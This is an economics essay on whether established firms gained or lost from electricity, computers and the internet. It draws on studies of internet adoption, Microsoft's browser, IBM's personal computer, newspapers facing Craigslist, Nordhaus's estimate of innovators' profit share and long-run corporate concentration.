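*Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) shows that firms treated cheap and costly uses of the same technology differently. It uses survey data that a market research firm had collected up to the end of 2000 on 86,879 American commercial establishments with more than 100 employees. Establishments of that size employed about two thirds of the workforce.

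They separated basic use, such as email and browsing, from advanced use, which changed a business's operations or added new services. Selling goods online and running internal business software over the internet were both advanced uses. After adjusting the sample to represent all establishments of this size, they found that 88.6 per cent had basic use and 12.6 per cent had advanced use, according to their 2004 summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

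Forman and colleagues call basic internet use "table stakes", the investment a firm needs to do business at all, and treat advanced use as a way to gain an advantage over competitors. This resembles the distinction between need and opportunity, but the survey did not test it, because it recorded which establishments used the internet without tracking what happened to those that didn't. About one in nine large establishments were operating without basic use when surveyed.

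The low figure for advanced use is more informative. Seven in eight large establishments did without it in 2000, which suggests that firms did not yet need it to survive. Some may have needed it later, and the share of companies using it was probably higher than the share of establishments, because a company with several sites could run its online sales from one of them.

Advanced use was rarer because each firm had to adapt the internet to its own business, while email needed very little adaptation. For advanced use, a firm might have to secure its website, connect the site to its existing computers and change how staff handled orders. Economists call this work co-invention because the user has to invent something too.

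### Whether late adopters paid a penalty

Some factories stayed open despite waiting a very long time to convert fully. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn long shafts in the 1960s, and one shoe factory in Maine did so until 1962. Factories that electrified late could also buy cheap power from a utility and machines designed to run on their own motors, both of which were scarce in 1900.

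But the factories that lasted until the 1960s may not be typical. Others may have closed in the 1920s and 1930s because their costs were too high, and a former employee's recollection of a Maine shoe factory is not evidence of how many did. A shoe factory may also have had less to gain than a locomotive works, which needed cranes to move heavy parts.

There is also evidence that waiting to electrify was costly. David and Wright find that in the 1920s, output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, and that this link grew stronger over the decade. A firm that kept its shafts while competitors made such gains would probably have had to accept lower prices. But David and Wright compare industries, so their findings do not show how late adopters fared against early adopters in the same industry.

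The evidence on computers and the internet is not decisive either. Goh and Kauffman found that internet banking improved banks' performance, which suggests that banks without it missed some profit, but not that they declined. More firms joined and left the stock market in the electricity and computer eras than in the decades between them, but firms leave for many reasons. A fair test would compare similar firms that got electricity or broadband at different times for reasons outside their control.

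The evidence suggests that factories that electrified late lost profit gradually rather than collapsing. Electrification took decades, and the old equipment still worked. A firm could therefore have been right to wait until its factory needed replacing, even if it earned less each year until then.

### Which adopters faced large costs

Electrification cost the most for firms with working factories designed around shafts. To get the full benefit, they had to rearrange or replace buildings and machines that might otherwise have lasted for decades. Utilities found it harder to sell power to these firms, especially those with their own generators, than to firms that were building new factories. Established firms could be in either group, since many were growing and needed new factories anyway. The historian Ethan Kapstein concluded that the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched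 to unit drive mainly to make expansion easier.

Small manufacturers could adopt electricity cheaply. Many had rented space in large buildings where the landlord's engine supplied the power, and electricity from a utility let them run their own machines without buying an engine. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to design and install the system free of charge. It later sent engineers to help customers raise production, because installing the motors did not automatically do so.

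Email and browsing cost firms little, but using the internet to change how they worked was expensive. This advanced use was most common in industries that had long relied on computers, such as finance, and in large cities, where firms could more easily hire outside specialists. An incumbent with experienced computer staff may therefore have had lower costs than an entrant that had to hire them. Most of the difference between cities and rural areas came from their mix of industries. Establishments in medium-sized and large urban areas were only about one percentage point more likely to have advanced use than rural establishments of the same size and industry.

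Ordinary firms could often afford the equipment they needed to adopt electricity, computers and the internet, but reorganising to use it was usually expensive. Reorganising an old factory could require heavy capital expenditure if the building had to be replaced. For an office with new software, most of the cost was staff time. A firm that bought a lot of equipment but kept its old methods could spend heavily and gain little, so capital expenditure is a poor guide to how well a firm had adapted.

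## How established firms fared when the internet arrived

In 1994 Microsoft expected online shopping and entertainment to become mass markets early in the 21st century, once homes had fast connections. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that many other firms expected the same. If that was right, an established firm could build its own online service slowly and still have it ready before most customers arrived.

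The web browser, a program that displays web pages, disrupted that timetable. It worked over an ordinary telephone line, and outside developers could build for the web without an online service's permission. Netscape, a new company whose browser was spreading quickly, went public in August 1995. By early 1996, many new companies were selling internet access across the United States, and AOL, the leading online service, had changed its strategy to embrace the web.

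Some incumbents also believed they had very little time to respond. Most people choose software that others already use and that developers write for, so an early leader can become and remain the standard. Microsoft concluded that it had only a short time to stop Netscape's browser from becoming the standard, and that a late or weak response would fail. Drug companies waited to see which biotechnology products succeeded, but firms that believe they have little time can't do that, so they will all invest at about the same time.

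This reasoning applies best to firms competing to set a standard. A bank or manufacturer with a website was not competing to set one, so it could start later, although a rival might take some of its customers in the meantime.

### Microsoft and the browser

In April 1994, Microsoft staff proposed making a web browser, but senior managers chose to provide only the software that connected Windows computers to the internet and to leave browsers to other firms. Windows had about 100 million users at the time, while only 4 to 6 million people were connected to any wide-area network, many of them scientists and engineers. The most popular browser had come from a university, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone would make much money from internet software. Microsoft was also already working on MSN, an online service that it would control.

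A small group of employees kept studying the web without senior managers' support. In April 1995 they arranged an evening of browsing for Gates, who spent much of the night at it. In a memo a month later, "The Internet Tidal Wave", he admitted the oversight and changed the company's priorities.

The browser could both help and hurt Microsoft. It gave people a reason to buy computers, so sales of Windows would rise whether or not Microsoft made a browser. It also opened up new businesses on the web that Microsoft could enter. But programs that ran inside a browser would work on any computer, which might give customers less reason to buy Windows. If that threat was real, Microsoft needed to respond just to keep its existing business, and its managers treated this as the most urgent problem.

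From 1995 Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing its browser, Internet Explorer. It set up a separate division for internet software, which grew to 4,500 people. The browser's first version came out alongside Windows 95 in August 1995 and was much worse than Netscape's. By the autumn of 1997 Microsoft had nearly caught up.

People would not have given up Netscape's browser for one that was only as good, so Microsoft also used its control of Windows. Its contracts required computer makers to install Internet Explorer on every new machine, and it threatened to retaliate against those that also supplied Netscape's browser. People were buying computers at a record pace, often to get online for the first time, so new users would soon outnumber those who had already chosen Netscape. Microsoft also paid small internet access companies to distribute only its browser. AOL insisted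 on a place on the Windows desktop, and Microsoft agreed, even though it had promised MSN special treatment there.

This strategy worked, but Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that Microsoft had started too late to win legally. The US government brought an antitrust case against the company. Microsoft's victory is therefore weak evidence that a typical incumbent could have caught up by spending enough, especially since few had a product that came with almost every new computer.

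Microsoft's browser and Windows divisions soon wanted different things. Netscape's browser ran on old versions of Windows and on Apple's computers, so Internet Explorer had to run on them too. The Windows division wanted it to run only on Windows 95, to give customers a reason to upgrade. Internet Explorer also had to match Netscape's browser at running web applications, which meant that Microsoft was helping to build an alternative to Windows.

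While Netscape was a threat, Microsoft's senior managers usually sided with the browser division. Once Internet Explorer was clearly gaining, they closed the division and gave the browser to the Windows group. Plans to make the browser work with other companies' software lapsed, and many employees who had wanted to build internet businesses left. MSN became a web portal, usually the second or third most popular, but its profits were never notable compared with those of the leading online companies. When Bresnahan and colleagues were writing, Microsoft still dominated PC software and had the most widely used browser, but it had little part in search, online shopping or social networks.

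Microsoft's managers may still have made the right choice. Windows and Office, its set of business programs, were by the same account the two largest streams of profit any company had ever created, and an independent browser business might have undermined both. We can't know which course would have earned more. Microsoft's retreat in the 1990s did not keep it out of the internet permanently, as it has since built a very large cloud computing business.

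### IBM and the personal computer

IBM had faced a similar choice fifteen years earlier. It dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that ran companies' accounts and operations. Personal computers were for hobbyists until the end of the 1970s, when office workers began to use them for spreadsheets and word processing.

IBM's managers understood that they did not have to enter the personal computer market. Personal computers posed no immediate threat to mainframes. About a decade later mainframes did face a serious threat, but it came mostly from makers of minicomputers and workstations, which were larger than personal computers and smaller than mainframes.

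Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, explain why competition for IBM's mainframes came from outside the mainframe market. IBM's customers and the firms that wrote software for them had invested so much in its mainframes that a rival could not sell those customers a direct substitute. Rivals instead built machines for people whom mainframes did not suit. These machines improved as their customers and software developers invested in them, until they were good enough to compete for IBM's main customers. The sequence resembles Christensen's account of disk drives. It also suggests that IBM could have run its personal computer business perfectly and still faced trouble in mainframes.

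IBM entered the market anyway. It gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to produce a computer, when its usual procedures would probably have taken two or three years. The chief executive protected the group from the rest of the company. Any senior manager who objected had to travel to headquarters at once to defend the objection, and nobody did in the following year. The group bought most parts from outside suppliers and turned to Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called, for the operating system. IBM published technical details so that other firms could make compatible products, and it sold the computer through shops such as Sears.

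The computer went on sale in 1981. The official forecast was little more than 200,000 sales, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

The success of IBM's personal computer division caused trouble with other divisions. The PCjr, a cheaper machine for the home, sold badly in 1984, and people inside and outside the company mocked its keyboard. For a small firm, a failure like this was a normal result of experimenting quickly. But IBM sold mainframes on its reputation for reliability, and managers elsewhere in the company thought the personal computer division was damaging that reputation. IBM's sales force also complained that it earned no commission when its corporate customers bought their computers from a shop.

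IBM began to limit its personal computer division's independence in 1983 and ended it in January 1985. After that, the division released new computers only after consulting the rest of the company. The computers were reliable but expensive and late. Other firms sold compatible machines for less, and one of them, Compaq, was the first to use Intel's 386 processor. IBM then redesigned its computer around technology that it alone controlled, partly to help personal computers get data from larger IBM machines, a feature few buyers wanted yet. In 1988 a group of rivals agreed on their own standard instead. By the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows defined the industry standard, and IBM eventually left the business.

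Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the reorganisation added delays and compromises that rivals did not face, and that this made IBM's loss of technical leadership inevitable, though not the exact timing of that loss. They also say it would be extremely difficult to work out what would have happened if IBM had chosen differently. The market was so competitive that an independent division might have lost its lead too.

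### How shared assets differ from cannibalisation

Bresnahan and colleagues propose that incumbents respond weakly because some assets belong to the whole firm and can't be duplicated for a new division, rather than because of fear of cannibalisation, the usual economic explanation. A firm's credit rating is one such asset. In the 2008 financial crisis, losses in one small unit of the insurer AIG cut off borrowing for all the others, however well they were run. A reputation is shared in much the same way when the old and new businesses sell to the same customers. If the old business needs a reputation for caution and the new one needs a reputation for speed, what helps one can harm the other.

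This can hold back a new business even without any fear of cannibalisation. For example, an established firm might earn 100 a year and stand to lose 20 of that to a new product, whoever sells it. An independent firm would earn 30 from the new product. So would a separate division of the established firm, but its occasional failures would damage the firm's reputation and cost the old business another 15. If managers of the old business ran the new one, they would prevent those failures, but the new product would come out more slowly and earn only 20.

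| | Old business | New business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells the new product | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A separate division sells it | 65 | 30 | 95 |
| Managers of the old business run it | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The old business loses 20 to the new product in every row, so the firm can't avoid cannibalisation by staying out of the market. Its most profitable choice is to enter and put the old business in charge, but the new business then earns a third less than an independent firm would. The gap may widen if rivals that don't have to compromise improve their products faster.

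Cannibalisation and shared assets also need different remedies. A firm reluctant to compete with itself can let a separate division do so. A separate division doesn't solve the problem of a shared reputation, because customers still see one company, so the firm may have to sell the new business or spin it off. IBM could perhaps have done this. It would have been harder for Microsoft, because its browser and Windows were so closely connected.

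IBM is better evidence than Microsoft for the shared-assets explanation, because its personal computers were not taking sales from its mainframes when the conflict began. Microsoft's managers feared that the browser would make Windows less valuable, which is close to a fear of cannibalisation, so it is harder to tell how much shared assets contributed. Two cases also can't show how common the problem is, and both companies entered other markets with little conflict of this kind, IBM in software services and Microsoft in video games.

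Reputation and distribution are complementary assets that often protect an incumbent, and at first they helped both IBM and Microsoft. Businesses bought the IBM personal computer because they trusted IBM's name, and Microsoft reached millions of people with Internet Explorer by including it with Windows. These assets became a problem only when the new businesses grew large enough to affect the old ones.

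### Newspapers and Craigslist

American newspapers had much more to lose from the internet in the short run than IBM had from the personal computer. In 2000 they earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers. Classified advertisements, the short notices for jobs, homes and used cars, brought in nearly $20 billion, which was about 40 per cent of advertising revenue and about a third of total revenue.

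Craigslist is a website for classified ads, most of which are free. It began in San Francisco in 1995 and expanded to other cities from 2000, reaching 115 local sites by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell to $26 billion by 2010, but that figure alone doesn't show how much harm Craigslist did, because a severe recession began in 2007 and advertisers were also moving to search engines and social networks.

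*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) uses Craigslist's gradual expansion to separate its effect from these other changes. It compares newspapers in places that Craigslist had reached with newspapers in places it had not. Suppose each newspaper starts with 20 employees, and staff then fall to 17 where Craigslist opens and to 19 elsewhere. The comparison attributes two of the three lost jobs to Craigslist and the third to changes that affected every paper.

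The method would fail if Craigslist had tended to open where newspapers were already in trouble. It mostly chose larger places with better internet access. After adjusting for size and internet access, the researchers found no link between when Craigslist arrived and local papers' circulation or staff numbers. Staff numbers had also followed similar trends in both groups before it arrived.

They then compared newspapers that relied heavily on classified advertising with those that did not. They had no direct record of classified revenue, so they checked whether each newspaper employed a classified advertising manager in 2000. Newspapers with such a manager gave about 35 per cent more pages to classifieds than similar ones without.

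The study covers more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. It counts the jobs listed in an industry yearbook, mostly managers and editors. The average paper had 21 of these jobs. After Craigslist arrived, papers with a classified manager lost about three more of them than other papers, or 14 per cent of the average. Their circulation per person fell by about 4 per cent of the average. Papers without a classified manager had no significant change in either. Craigslist also had no significant effect on the number of newspapers in a county. The true effects may all be slightly larger than estimated, because people without a local Craigslist site could sometimes use one nearby.

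*Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), by Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu, examines how Craigslist affected newspapers' prices. Seamans reports in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* that the price of a classified advertisement fell by 20.7 per cent at papers that relied heavily on classifieds. He and Zhu estimate that advertisers saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. That is only about 3 per cent of what newspapers would have earned from classifieds in those eight years if revenue had stayed at its 2000 level.

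Craigslist therefore seems to explain a fairly small part of the industry's decline, though it opened many of its sites only towards the end of that period. Both studies also measure only differences between newspapers, so they leave out any advertising that a national job site or search engine took from every paper at once. The results are still strong evidence that online competition harmed incumbents.

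### Whether investment could have saved classified advertising

A newspaper could have opened its own free website for notices before Craigslist arrived, but it would have given up most of the revenue it was trying to protect. Opening first would have helped, because sellers want to advertise where most buyers are looking, which gives the first popular site in a city an advantage. Consistent with this, visits to Craigslist rose soon after it opened a local site and kept growing for years. Craigslist charged only for a few kinds of notice, such as job advertisements in some large cities. Newspapers could not expect it to raise its prices later, because its founder, Craig Newmark, cared more about providing a useful service than about profit.

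In 2000, a newspaper with the industry's average revenue mix earned 20 of every 60 in revenue from classifieds, 29 from other advertising and 11 from readers. If it did nothing and lost all its classified revenue, it would be left with 40. If it instead spent 2 a year on a website that earned 4 by charging employers, it would be left with 42. The website would be profitable, but it would prevent only a tenth of the decline.

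Newspapers might have done better by charging for classified ads on a website that was already the most popular in its market. The Norwegian newspaper group Schibsted built a very profitable business this way with its site Finn.no. An American paper that waited until Craigslist was established was much less likely to succeed at this, because advertisers could already reach local buyers for free.

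Most exposed newspapers seem to have cut back instead. Seamans reports that newspapers that relied on classified ads became less likely to offer their content online. Djourelova and colleagues found that these newspapers cut editors who covered politics but made no significant cuts to sports or entertainment editors. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts 2025) reports that, in the final version of their study (Djourelova, Durante and Martin 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*), mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12 per cent.

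The papers probably lost some readers because of these cuts. In surveys, the people who stopped reading were mainly those likely to be interested in the news, and an interest in classifieds made no difference. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers, told Butts that most readers "weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars". Higher prices may also have driven some readers away. Seamans and Zhu found that exposed papers raised subscription prices by 3.3 per cent, but Djourelova and colleagues found no significant increase.

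Keeping the editors would not have made up for the lost advertising. In the example, the newspaper loses 20 from classifieds and has 40 left from other advertising. If it also loses 4 per cent of its readers, and its other advertising falls in proportion, it loses another 1.6. Keeping a full newsroom could have saved at most that 1.6, before paying the editors' salaries. Investment could have slowed the decline of a newspaper like this, but the old revenue depended on advertisers having no cheaper way to reach local buyers.

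### Sorting the cases by outcome

The incumbents with reliable figures don't cover all four combinations of heavy or light investment and gain or loss. Neither study of newspapers recorded how much each newspaper spent on the internet, and IBM's case predates the web.

| Outcome | Case | Investment or scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested heavily and gained | Microsoft's browser, 1995 to 1998 | More than $100 million a year | Overcame Netscape's lead and kept its dominance in PC software |
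| Invested heavily and lost | IBM's personal computer, 1981 to 1988 | Division with revenue above $4 billion by 1984 | Lost control of the standard and later left the business |
| Lost, spending unknown | Newspapers reliant on classifieds, 1995 to 2010 | Not recorded | 14 per cent fewer listed jobs, 4 per cent lower circulation |
| Held steady against Craigslist, spending unknown | Other local newspapers, 1995 to 2010 | Not recorded | No significant change in jobs or circulation |

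The table offers little evidence that heavy investment determined which established firms did well. IBM and Microsoft both spent heavily and built capable new businesses, but their results differed. Among newspapers, the best predictor of the damage from Craigslist was how much they had relied on classified advertising before it arrived.

Some of these entries also depend on when and what we measure. IBM's personal computer would have been in the first row in 1984, when it was one of the most successful new products any incumbent had launched. Microsoft is in the first row because it kept Windows dominant, but it would move to the second if we judged it by the new businesses it built on the web in those years.

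The choice of cases matters even more. Investment would look futile if the cases also included Blockbuster, a video rental chain that built an online service and still went bankrupt in 2010, and essential if they included Walmart, which built a large online shop and is still one of the world's biggest retailers. Historians also have more reason to write about firms that responded dramatically than about firms that did little and came to no harm, though doing little was common. Most of the large American workplaces that Forman and colleagues studied made no advanced use of the internet in 2000, and hardly any of the companies that ran them appear in case histories like these. The newspaper studies avoid this problem by including ordinary papers as well as famous successes and failures, but they cover only one industry, which was unusually exposed to the internet.

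## Whether customers, new firms or old firms captured the growth

Much of the classified revenue that newspapers lost to Craigslist became savings for advertisers, not income for Craigslist. Across a whole economy, established firms can likewise lose business to a new technology without new firms earning much from it, because customers get most of the benefit. National figures on profits, share prices and firm size give some idea of how common this is.

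### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the benefit from new technology as profit between 1948 and 2001. He counted only "Schumpeterian" profit, which is profit above the normal return that investors require for their money and risk. A firm whose research earned just a normal return would therefore count as capturing none of the benefit.

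Suppose a product costs 100 to make and competition keeps its price at 100. An innovation then cuts the cost to 90. Nordhaus estimates that the innovator keeps about 7 per cent of the saving in the first year, so the price falls to 90.70. The innovator earns 0.70 on each unit, and customers save 9.30.

The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the innovation and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes that it shrinks at 20 per cent a year.

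| Years after the innovation | Share of the saving the innovator keeps | Innovator's profit per unit | Customers' saving per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 0.70 | 9.30 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.26 | 9.74 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.09 | 9.91 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.99 |

The last step is to add up all the years. Suppose the saving is worth 100 to the whole economy in its first year and grows with the economy at 3 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, all the savings together are worth 100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or 1,429, today. The innovator's part starts at 7 and grows at the same rate, but it also erodes by 20 per cent a year, so it is worth 7 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or about 26. That is 1.8 per cent of the total. Nordhaus's figure is a little higher, probably because of rounding. His eight main estimates of the first-year share average 8.3 per cent, and starting from 8.3 gives 2.2 per cent.

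The innovator's share is so low partly because most of the benefit comes in later years, when the innovator keeps almost none of it.

### How reliable the estimate is

Nordhaus inferred the first-year share by comparing profit margins with productivity growth. Margins across American business rose only slightly when productivity grew faster, but they should have risen noticeably if innovators kept much of the value they created. His estimates of the first-year share ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 per cent, depending on the method.

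He could not estimate the rate of erosion from the same data. When he tried a version of the model that followed profits from year to year, it implied that innovators' profits grew over time rather than eroded, so he dropped it. The 20 per cent rate comes from studies of how long firms keep paying to renew their patents, and other research puts the rate between 10 and 25 per cent.

Innovators' estimated share of the total benefit stays small whether profits erode slowly or quickly. If profits erode at 10 per cent a year, the same data imply a first-year share of about 3.6 per cent, and the calculation above then gives innovators 1.5 per cent of the total benefit. If profits erode at 40 per cent a year, the first-year share is about 17 per cent and innovators get 2.6 per cent of the total. Nordhaus's own range is 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

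Other problems are harder to settle. Foreign inventions also raise American productivity, but their profits go abroad, and Nordhaus could not tell which way this distorts the result. The total benefit includes improvements that no firm could have charged for, such as better weather forecasts, so a firm with its own patented invention would usually keep more than the average. The method also does not separate lower prices from higher wages, so some of the benefit attributed to customers may have gone to workers.

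Industries differ widely from the average. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of a new drug while the patent lasts. Farming productivity has grown very rapidly, but neither farmers nor farm equipment makers have become especially profitable as a result.

Overall company profits are consistent with a low figure. Over four decades, American corporations outside finance earned an average after-tax return of 5.9 per cent a year on their capital, very close to their cost of capital. That left little room, on average, for large extra profits from innovation.

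### Why a small share can still make a firm rich

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the boom in computer, software and communications companies in the late 1990s. If these industries make up 5 per cent of a $10 trillion economy and their productivity starts to grow by 15 per cent a year, the first year's growth adds about $75 billion a year in benefits to the economy. If the companies keep 7 per cent of the gains at first, their market value should rise by about $410 billion.

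Investors added close to $5.8 trillion to the value of such companies between 1995 and 2000. To justify that increase, the companies would have had to keep at least half of the gains for a long time. Instead, the three industries for which Nordhaus had figures lost a combined $8 billion in 2000 and kept losing money over the next two years. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blames the boom on a mistake like that of an alchemist who learns to make gold but forgets that plentiful gold will be cheap.

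But $410 billion is still a lot of money for each company if only a few share it. The 2.2 per cent is also a net figure for all innovators, so one company can gain more than the group does as a whole. Suppose a technology is worth $1 trillion in total, one company makes $30 billion from it, and nine rivals lose $8 billion between them. Innovators as a group have then kept $22 billion, or 2.2 per cent.

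Firms that ignore a new technology can lose money even when innovators capture only a small share of the gains. In the earlier example, the price fell to 90.70, so a producer whose costs stayed at 100 would lose 9.30 on every unit. For that producer, the innovation is what Clemons and Weber call a strategic necessity.

Nordhaus's estimate also combines the profits of all businesses, so we need data on individual companies to see how new and old firms divided the gains that did not go to customers.

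### New and old companies on the stock market

Boyan Jovanovic, working with Jeremy Greenwood, Bart Hobijn and Peter Rousseau, used share prices to study who captured the growth. The value of companies on the American stock market fell from 113 per cent of national output in 1968 to 45 per cent in 1974 and stayed near that level for a decade. By 1996 it had reached 132 per cent. Companies already on the market in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996, according to Jovanovic's *Technology and the Stock Market* (2000).

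Jovanovic's explanation is that large companies are good at small improvements but bad at major changes, because their employees have outdated training and an interest in keeping the old methods. When investors realise that a major technology is coming, they value established companies less. The firms that will gain from it are still small and private, so their growing value does not show up in the stock market until they go public. Microsoft, for example, went public only in 1986.

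However, a company can miss most of the growth without declining. Suppose established companies make up the whole of a stock market worth 100, which then grows to 300. If they account for a fifth of the rise, their value increases to 140, while their share of the market falls to 47 per cent. By the definitions used here, these companies missed an opportunity, but the figures don't show that they needed to invest.

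Market value also understates what the owners of old companies received. A company that pays out all its profit in dividends may add nothing to the market's total value, although its shareholders have the money. A private company adds its full value to the total on the day it joins the stock market, even if it has been worth the same amount for years.

Jovanovic also followed companies that had joined the market before 1935. Until the early 1970s, their share of its total value fell by 2.2 per cent a year, a rate that would leave them with 64 per cent of their original share after 20 years. After 1974 it fell by 3.4 per cent a year, which would leave them with half over the same period. He thinks the decline sped up probably because newer companies were better at absorbing computers. But old companies lost share even in decades without a new general-purpose technology. Only about a third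 of their yearly loss after 1974 came on top of the earlier rate, and computers may not explain all of that third.

### The companies that listed in the 1920s

Companies that joined the stock market in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998, far more than those from any other decade before the 1960s. They were worth almost as much as those that joined in the 1970s, although investment in the 1970s was nearly four times as large. Few companies left the market during the Depression, which Jovanovic takes as a sign that the 1920s arrivals had good products and technology.

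These companies listed about 30 years after the electricity era began. Many sold products for newly electrified homes and factories, so they shared in the gains despite listing late.

But companies that are new to the stock market are not always newly founded. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, Procter & Gamble dates from 1837, Kimberly-Clark from 1872 and Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, from 1886. All three joined the market in the 1920s but were already in business when the electricity era began in 1894, so some of the success of the 1920s arrivals belongs to old firms.

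Jovanovic and Rousseau measure entry by comparing the value of companies that join the stock market each year with the value of the whole market. By this measure, entry surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. A general weakness of using new listings is that they record when companies go public rather than when they were founded, and some of the surge came from companies going public sooner. Intel did so four years after its founding and Amazon after three, whereas the drug company Pfizer, founded in 1849, waited until 1944.

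### What weakens the case for new firms

Jovanovic and Rousseau call the evidence that young firms do better in these eras "mixed, but positive overall". One positive result is that the average age of the largest companies was flat or falling during much of the electricity and computer eras. If the same companies had stayed on top, their average age would have risen by one year every year, so younger companies must have been replacing older ones.

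The comparison of industries is much less convincing. If new firms brought in the technology, the industries with the most new listings should have adopted it most heavily. Across 15 manufacturing industries, differences in electricity use explained only 3 per cent of the variation in new listings. For computers, the figure was 1 per cent. Neither result was statistically significant.

They also tested whether older companies' shares did worse in industries that came to use computers heavily. Between 1971 and 1975, age was if anything an advantage in those industries. The expected disadvantage appeared only when they measured share prices over about 20 years or more. By then the sample had shrunk from 2,218 companies to fewer than 1,000, because the test leaves out companies that had since failed or been acquired. A similar test for the 1890s had only 56 companies and found no clear effect.

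Shares in small companies did nearly four times as well as those in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1974 and 1982. Large companies then caught up, and by 1990 the ratio between the two was back at its 1968 level. Jovanovic credits the threat of takeovers and the growing use of share options, which gave managers more reason to raise the share price. He adds that many of the large companies in 2000 were young, including Microsoft, Cisco and Dell. The recovery of large companies as a group therefore does not mean that the companies that were large in 1968 recovered.

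The cause of the fall in share prices in 1973 and 1974 is also in dispute. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, attribute the fall to computers. They assume that investors foresaw the computer revolution by early 1973, less than two years after Intel's first microprocessor, and that incumbents resisted it. The jump in oil prices is an obvious alternative explanation, but Jovanovic replies that the shares that fell most were in industries that used a lot of computers, and that shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no more than others.

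This counts against the oil explanation, but computer-intensive industries may have had something else in common that hurt their shares. Shares also didn't crash in a similar way when electricity arrived in the early 1890s. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that investors recognised the value of electricity more gradually, or that the stock market of the time, which was mostly railways, was too narrow to reflect it. Whatever caused the crash, companies from 1968 still received less than a fifth of the later growth.

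### The growing share of the largest firms

Data on the size of firms seem at first to show the opposite. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics on all American corporations from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

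| Share of assets owned by the largest 1 per cent | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |

The largest 1 per cent of American corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. The trend does not depend on this growth in numbers, because the share of a fixed number of firms rose too. The 100 largest manufacturers owned around 20 per cent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 per cent by the 1970s.

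The timing is broadly what we would expect if technology were responsible. Concentration rose most in manufacturing while factories were adopting electricity and mass production, and most in services and shops after computers arrived. An earlier version of the study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), found that concentration rose most in industries where research and information technology made up a growing share of investment. Those industries also tended to grow faster over periods of about 20 years, so large firms were gaining a bigger share of a growing total.

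The 2022 version explains the link through economies of scale, which can make an investment worthwhile for a large incumbent but not for a small one. Suppose a firm can make a product for 9 a unit with its old equipment, or spend 1,000 on a new system and make it for 5. The system saves 4 a unit, so it pays for itself only if the firm sells more than 250 units. A firm that sells 1,000 units would gain 3,000 by investing, while a firm that sells 100 would lose 600. The large firm can then cut its price and grow, but the small one may survive without investing if its product is different enough.

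The link with technology spending could also run the other way, because large firms may report their research more fully. An industry that became concentrated for some other reason would then appear to spend more. The researchers checked this with data on important patents and found a similar pattern, although those data cover few industries outside manufacturing. The 2024 version of the study leaves out the analysis of technology spending. In a summary, Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma say only that persistent economic forces appear important and that causes are hard to establish.

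Large firms came to sell much more, but their profit margins did not rise steadily. Corporate profits as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and then rose slightly. The largest 1 per cent of firms earned higher margins than the rest throughout, but the gap did not noticeably widen. This is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that customers get most of the benefit.

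Sales also became more concentrated outside the United States. *Business Concentration around the World*, by Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, presents long-run data for ten other countries in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. In the countries with sales figures, the largest 1 per cent of firms typically made about 50 per cent of sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent in the 2010s. The share of jobs at the largest employers stayed at roughly half. One possible reason is that large firms, especially in manufacturing, expanded by adding machines instead of workers.

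### Why the same firms did not stay on top

None of these figures track individual firms over time. The largest 1 per cent in 2018 could have been the same firms as in 1931, their competitors or companies that did not exist in 1931. Concentration can rise even when the leading firm loses its position, for example if one firm has half of a market in 1950 and a different firm has 80 per cent of it in 2000.

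In the United States, most of the leaders changed. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and Zimmermann, 2024) compares *Fortune* magazine's 1955 list of the largest American industrial companies with its 2018 list. Only 21 per cent of the 1955 companies were still on the list in 2018. Another 21 per cent had become part of a company on the 2018 list, but some of these had sold themselves because they were in trouble. U.S. Steel, for instance, bought National Steel in a bankruptcy sale.

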